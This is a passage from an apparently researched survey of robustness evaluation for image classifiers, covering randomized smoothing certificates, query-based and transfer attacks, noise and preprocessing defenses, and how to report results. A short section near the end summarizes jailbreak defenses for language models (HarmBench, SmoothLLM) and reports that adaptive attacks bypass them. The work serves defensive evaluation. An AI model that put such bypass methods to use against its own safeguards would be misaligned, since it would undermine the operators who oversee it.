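| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | Smoothed system | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% |
| Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025 | Smoothed system | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
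| Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025 | Smoothed system | 74% | 64% | 40% |
| Hu and colleagues, 2026 | Network itself | not reported | 22.4% | not reported |

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) report the highest scores in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They searched for noise that the diffusion model removes badly and trained the classifier on the resulting images. They tested only 100 ImageNet images, so the margin of error is about nine percentage points. Their own version of the 2022 method, with a classifier fine-tuned on ordinary denoised images, scored 68% and 59% at the two smaller radii. The improvement is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

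At a radius of 1.0, smoothing certifies more than twice as many images as the best Lipschitz network. Hu and colleagues' network for that radius classifies 41.0% of clean images correctly. A separate network trained for a radius of 36/255, or 0.14, has 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy.

The gap is narrower on CIFAR-10. The largest Lipschitz network has 92.7% clean accuracy and certifies 81.7% at a radius of 0.14 and 55.8% at 0.42. Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% at the slightly larger radius of 0.5, using a classifier pretrained on a much bigger dataset. With a WideResNet that used only CIFAR-10 data, they still reached 63.8%. A developer who wants a guarantee for the network itself therefore has to accept somewhat lower certified accuracy.

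Smoothing also requires choosing a noise level, because low noise can't certify large radii and high noise destroys detail. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) choose the level separately for each image. An attacker might alter the image so that the system picks a worse level, so the method also smooths the component that picks it. The final certified radius is the smaller of the radii certified for that component and for the classifier. The proof is formalised in Lean, a proof-checking language.

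On ImageNet, their system certifies 60.6% of images at a radius of 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0 and 17.0% at 2.0. The 2022 method with fixed noise of 0.5 certified 64.4%, 52.4% and 0% in the same tests. A single system can therefore cover the whole range of radii, but it certifies fewer images than fixed noise at the smaller ones.

### Weak guarantees under the l-infinity norm

*Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) explains that a smoothing radius, which is measured in l2, must be divided by √d to give an l-infinity guarantee for an input with d values. This is because the largest change allowed by an l-infinity limit of ε changes every value by ε, which gives an l2 length of ε√d. For an ImageNet picture, √d is 388, so the radius of 1.16 becomes 0.003, or about three quarters of one colour level. RobustBench's ImageNet budget is four levels. Certifying four levels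 with p_A at 99% would require noise of about 667 levels, more than twice the full colour range.

The theorem applies to DiffPure when an operator takes a majority vote, but attacks can still succeed because they can change the image by more than the certified radius. With its usual CIFAR-10 settings, DiffPure's noise is equivalent to a σ of about 0.17. By the same arithmetic, even 100,000 unanimous votes would certify an l2 radius of only 0.64, while a change of 8/255 to every value has an l2 length of 1.74.

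Other kinds of noise don't solve the problem. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved that for a large class of noise distributions, the largest certifiable l-infinity radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved that any noise giving such guarantees for every base classifier must eventually obscure the image as d grows. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) derives a similar limit for methods that use only the probability of a correct label. It also notes that collecting more information about f can give larger certificates, which may offer a way round these limits, though one method that does this is 100 times slower.

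Deterministic methods can certify l-infinity changes directly. Interval bound propagation, for example, calculates the range of values each unit could take if every pixel varied within the budget. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists a CIFAR-10 network trained in this way with 48.9% clean accuracy and 35.3% certified accuracy at 8/255. The network's accuracy under attack was 35.4%, so the certificate is almost exact. The best adversarially trained network has 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget, but no proof of robustness. A perfect certificate could add only 0.1 points to the first network's certified accuracy, so most of the difference must come from how the networks were built and trained.

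Certified networks do better when the changes to the input are smaller. The same comparison includes one with 79.8% clean and 62.7% certified accuracy at 2/255. At 8/255, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz-based methods as the state of the art, so the record at that size is probably above 35.3%.

### The cost of a certificate

Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, timed several smoothing methods on one high-end processor. A classifier trained on noisy images took 1 minute 20 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture using 100,000 noisy copies. The one-step diffusion denoiser took 3 minutes 52 seconds with only 10,000 copies, and a many-step denoiser with repeated votes took 52 minutes.

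The paper's own method trains one network to represent an image the same way at different noise levels, so it needs no separate denoiser. With 10,000 copies, it takes six seconds and certifies 62.6% of images at a radius of 0.5. The more accurate version in the table uses 100,000 copies and takes 1 minute 41 seconds.

In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) avoid most of the runs by calculating how noise would spread through the network. They report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices and describe the result as a formal guarantee. But the calculation treats most of the network as linear around the image. That approximation is meant for small changes, and smoothing noise is large. The confidence level covers errors from sampling the approximate distribution, not errors in the approximation itself, so the method's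 certified scores aren't directly comparable with those from running the real network on noisy copies.

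## When the defended system is the right thing to measure

Users and attackers of a deployed classifier reach the network through the operator's software, which usually resizes and crops each image first. The software may also compress the image, add noise, or limit how many images one account can submit. Anyone deciding whether to rely on the product needs to know how all of this behaves together. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) point out that researchers had mostly tested attacks on the network alone, and they argue for evaluating the entire pipeline.

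The system can be weaker than the network inside it. Some resizing methods keep only a fraction of a large picture's pixels, so an attacker who changes just those pixels can make the small version look like a different picture. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2022) combined this weakness with the classifier's own errors and found that most existing defences for the resizing step failed against the combined attack.

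A test of the system can also use a more realistic attacker, since many attackers know neither the weights nor the defence. Such an attacker can try adversarial images made on a substitute network (a transfer attack) or query the system, which may return scores for every class or only a label.

### Small random noise against repeated queries

An attacker who sees scores but has no gradients can estimate a slope by comparing two nearby images:

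$$\hat g=\frac{f(x+\mu u)-f(x)}{\mu}\,u ,$$

where u is a random direction and μ sets the size of the step. The comparison works only if the score changes because of the step. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, reported that a little random noise on each input neutralises most attacks of this kind, with almost no loss of accuracy or speed.

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, showed that the effect of the operator's noise depends on its size relative to the attacker's step. Suppose a step raises the score by 0.001, while the noise makes each score vary with a standard deviation of 0.01. Comparing the scores before and after the step then gives the right sign only 53% of the time. A step ten times as large gives the right sign 76% of the time. Averaging ten comparisons of the small step gives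 the right sign 59% of the time and takes ten times as many queries.

Attackers can therefore undo much of the protection by taking larger steps. With noise and steps both at 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale, one attack on CIFAR-10 almost never failed. Qin and colleagues say this is why earlier work overestimated the protection from small noise. But larger steps make the slope estimate less accurate. On ImageNet, increasing the step from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the same attack's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

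Qin and colleagues then ran seven attacks, tuning the step size and the amount of averaging for each. Six could change each pixel value by up to 0.05, or about 13 colour levels, and the seventh used an l2 limit. All seven could make up to 10,000 queries per image. The table gives the failure rate of the most successful attack on each system.

| System | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, best attack fails | ImageNet, clean accuracy | ImageNet, best attack fails |
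|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96.60% | 0% | 74.90% | 0% |
| Ordinary network with noise | 93.60% | 5.0% | 73.00% | 10.1% |
| Network fine-tuned on noisy images, with noise | 92.40% | 37.8% | 71.15% | 14.6% |
| Adversarially trained network | 89.48% | 47.6% | 61.60% | 15.9% |
| Adversarially trained network with noise | 87.40% | 73.0% | 58.15% | 38.6% |

Adding noise to the input of an ordinary network stopped some attacks fairly often but did little against the best one. With an adversarially trained network, the noise added 23 to 25 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 3.5 points. This is a substantial benefit against an attacker limited to queries.

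The paper also argues that averaging helps the attacker only to a limited extent, because an upper bound on the attacker's error stays above zero however many queries the attacker averages. But the real error could be much smaller than that bound. In the paper's tests on CIFAR-10, averaging ten queries at a time cut Square Attack's failure rate from 30.1% to 12.1% within the same limit of 10,000 queries. On ImageNet, another attack's failure rate fell only from 76.2% to 69.1%, even with ten times as many queries.

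Noise is a bigger obstacle when the system returns only a label. Label-only attacks assume that the classifier is deterministic, as *Closing the Gap* (2023) explains. They typically start with a correctly labelled image and a mislabelled one, test the midpoint between them, and keep whichever half contains the change of label. One random answer can make the attacker discard the wrong half. The attack in *PopSkipJump* (2021) repeats queries as often as the noise requires. It performed about equally well across different levels and types of noise, including the noise used by several published randomised defences. Against such an attacker, noise mainly raises the number of queries. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) studies a defence that adds noise to the network's internal features instead of the image.

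### Preprocessing that the attacker has to discover

Ordinary preprocessing can hinder an attacker even if nobody intended it as a defence. Sitawarin and colleagues considered an attacker who sees only labels, has a limited number of queries and knows nothing else about the system. They measured how far the attacker had to change an ImageNet picture, in l2 distance, before a ResNet-18 mislabelled it. A larger distance means a weaker attack. The table shows results for one such attack, HopSkipJump.

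| Preprocessing | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224 pixels, nearest pixel | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224 pixels, blending pixels | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Learned compression | 25.1 | 15.8 |

The resizing explains the measured ratio of 4.6 in the third row. Shrinking a picture from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side by picking the nearest pixel keeps about one pixel in 21. An attacker who doesn't know which pixels are kept has to change all of them, which makes the total change about √21, or 4.6, times as long as changing only the kept ones. An attacker who knows the resizing method can attack the small picture and then work out the smallest change to the large picture that produces the same result.

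Once the attacker knew about the JPEG step, the system was easier to fool than the bare network, with a distance of 1.5 compared with 3.6. Rounding may be the cause, since it can enlarge a change that crosses a threshold. Learned compression still more than quadrupled the distance for an informed attacker. It may block some changes, or the attack may handle it badly, because the attack assumes that applying the preprocessor twice has the same effect as applying it once, which isn't true of learned codecs.

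An attacker can identify the preprocessor with few queries. Sitawarin and colleagues first find two almost identical images that the system labels differently, so that nearly any disturbance would change one of the labels. They then guess a preprocessor and alter both images in ways it would erase. If the labels stay the same over several trials, the guess is probably right. They tested this on ten publicly hosted ImageNet models in each experiment.

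| What the attacker has to identify | Average queries |
|---|---|
| Resizing, from a list of common settings | 49 |
| Cropping, any amount | 52 |
| JPEG quality, from 50 to 100 | 70 |
| Resizing, any size from 200 to 800 pixels | 632 |

The attacks kept improving for about 10,000 queries, so identifying the preprocessor adds between 0.5% and 6% to the number of queries, and the attacker needs to do it only once per system. An attacker unaware of the preprocessor never caught up, however many queries they used. The method requires the true preprocessor to be on the attacker's list of guesses. It would also need changes to work against a randomised preprocessor, because the labels could then vary even after a correct guess.

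### Limited attacks on robust networks

Intrinsic robustness doesn't depend on the attacker's ignorance, and recent tests suggest that attackers with limited knowledge do badly against networks that have it. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran 13 black-box attacks on two versions of a ResNet-50, using 5,000 ImageNet images and a perturbation budget of 4/255. Eleven of the attacks succeeded on more than 40% of images against the ordinary version, but none succeeded on more than 17% against the adversarially trained one.

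They then tested nine models from RobustBench. The table gives success rates for five of them. The last column gives the rate for the best attack that used substitute networks, all of which were ordinary.

| Network | AutoAttack | Square Attack | Best attack with substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 20.6% | 4.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 16.1% | 3.6% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.9% | 15.1% | 3.2% |
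| ConvNeXt-L | 26.0% | 8.6% | 1.5% |
| Swin-L | 26.0% | 8.7% | 1.3% |

Networks that resist AutoAttack also tend to resist attackers with less access. The main exception was an ensemble of a robust network and an ordinary one, which ranked second under AutoAttack but did worse than much older models against several transfer attacks. Djilani and colleagues suggest that this happened because the attackers used ordinary networks as substitutes, and these resembled the ordinary network in the ensemble.

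The low transfer rates partly reflect a poor choice of substitute. When the attackers used robust networks as substitutes, the best success rate on Swin-L rose from 1.3% to 12.6%, so public robust models can help attackers as well as defenders. But against an ordinary target, robust substitutes lowered success by 35 percentage points on average, so an attacker has to guess what kind of network the system contains. The study did not cover random preprocessing.

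### When secrecy or query limits fail

A score against limited attackers applies only while the limits hold. In *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization*, Khan, Khan and colleagues (2019) added noise to the class probabilities that a system reports. This greatly reduced the success of attackers who could only make queries, even when they averaged over the noise. An attacker with the weights overcame the noise by averaging a small number of runs, and could also run the network without it.

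In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained a network against transfer attacks from public models, which they consider a more realistic threat than white-box attacks. On ImageNet it kept 62% accuracy under the strongest such attack, compared with 36% for the best adversarially trained model, and its clean accuracy was only two percentage points below that of an undefended network. These figures don't show how robust the network would be if an attacker obtained its weights. A standard white-box test of the network alone can measure that, because the defence is in the weights.

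Query limits fail if the operator can't tell which queries belong to one attack. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed keeping a history of queries and looking for sequences that seem to build an adversarial example. It also introduced a way to disguise those sequences, so such detectors need adaptive testing too. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti and colleagues (2023) argue that counting total queries is misleading because a system that filters harmful content may suspend an account after a few flagged images, and existing label-only attacks submit many images that would be flagged. Suspensions do protect the system, but that protection depends on the operator's account policy and disappears if new accounts are easy to get. It also does little against transfer attacks, which may need only one submission.

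### Safeguards within and around language models

Language-model developers face the same choice between changing the model and adding defences around it. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a standard test of whether models refuse harmful requests, distinguishes model-level defences from system-level ones. Model-level defences include safety training and adversarial training, while system-level defences include filters on prompts and responses, and steps that paraphrase or otherwise alter a prompt before the model receives it.

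HarmBench can test a model together with a defence, but its published comparison of 33 models focuses on model-level defences. It classes system prompts, an operator's standing instructions to the model, as model-level, although they leave the weights unchanged. The models it tests respond deterministically, so it needs no rule for scoring an attack that works on some tries and fails on others. Many products choose words partly at random, so a user who asks again may get a different answer. Unlike image tests, HarmBench sets no perturbation budget, so an attacker may write any prompt.

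*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapted randomised smoothing to prompts. The system makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and gets a response to every copy. A judge decides which responses are harmful, and the system returns one of the responses in the majority. If each altered copy has an 80% chance of getting a harmless response, most of the responses to five copies will be harmless 94% of the time.

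The method has a formula for its success rate, but unlike the proof for images, the formula assumes that an adversarial prompt stops working once a certain number of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) proposes a probabilistic certificate for the same method. Changing characters also makes ordinary prompts harder to understand, so *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposes voting over the responses to rewritten prompts that keep the original meaning. Both approaches require generating several responses to every prompt.

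*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks could bypass defences against both harmful requests and malicious instructions hidden in a model's input.

### Reporting a result

A report on a defended system should show what the network contributes, what the defence adds, and which parts depend on an attacker's ignorance.

1. State the threat model: the norm and budget, what the attacker knows, which outputs they see and how many queries they can make. Say how the operator enforces each limit.
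2. Attack the bare network with a standard test.
3. Attack the defended system with an adaptive attack, using the same images and budget, and put the result beside the bare network's. Give the lowest accuracy that any attack produced.
4. If the product's safety case relies on limited access, test that separately on both the network and the system.
5. For a randomised system, give the counting rule and the number of runs. As Gao and colleagues and Lucas and colleagues showed, randomness can appear to help under one rule and hurt under another.
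6. Give the loss in clean accuracy and the extra running time.

In an invented example, a company runs an adversarially trained photo classifier behind a step that adds noise and then removes it. The tester uses 1,000 photographs and an l-infinity budget of 4/255. The attacker with full knowledge has the weights and the code but not the random numbers. The limited attacker sees only labels and can make 10,000 queries per photograph, a limit the company enforces per account.

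| Test | Bare network | Defended system |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, one run | 76.0% | 74.0% |
| Full knowledge, one run | 52.0% | 53.5% |
| Full knowledge, all of ten runs right | 52.0% | 46.0% |
| Full knowledge, majority of eleven runs | 52.0% | 54.0% |
| Limited attacker, defence unknown, one run | 61.0% | 68.0% |
| Limited attacker, defence identified, one run | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Time per photograph | 10 ms | 16 ms, or 176 ms with voting |

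The bare network's figures come from AutoAttack and a label-only attack. The full-knowledge figures for the system come from 200 steps of PGD through the whole defence, averaging 20 random draws per step. All three counting rules use the same attacked images.

The company could fairly say that the defence adds seven points against a limited attacker who hasn't identified it, but not that it clearly helps against an attacker with full knowledge. In the latter case, the gain is 1.5 points on one run, with a margin of error of about three points. An attacker who can submit the same image ten times does better against the defended system than against the network alone.
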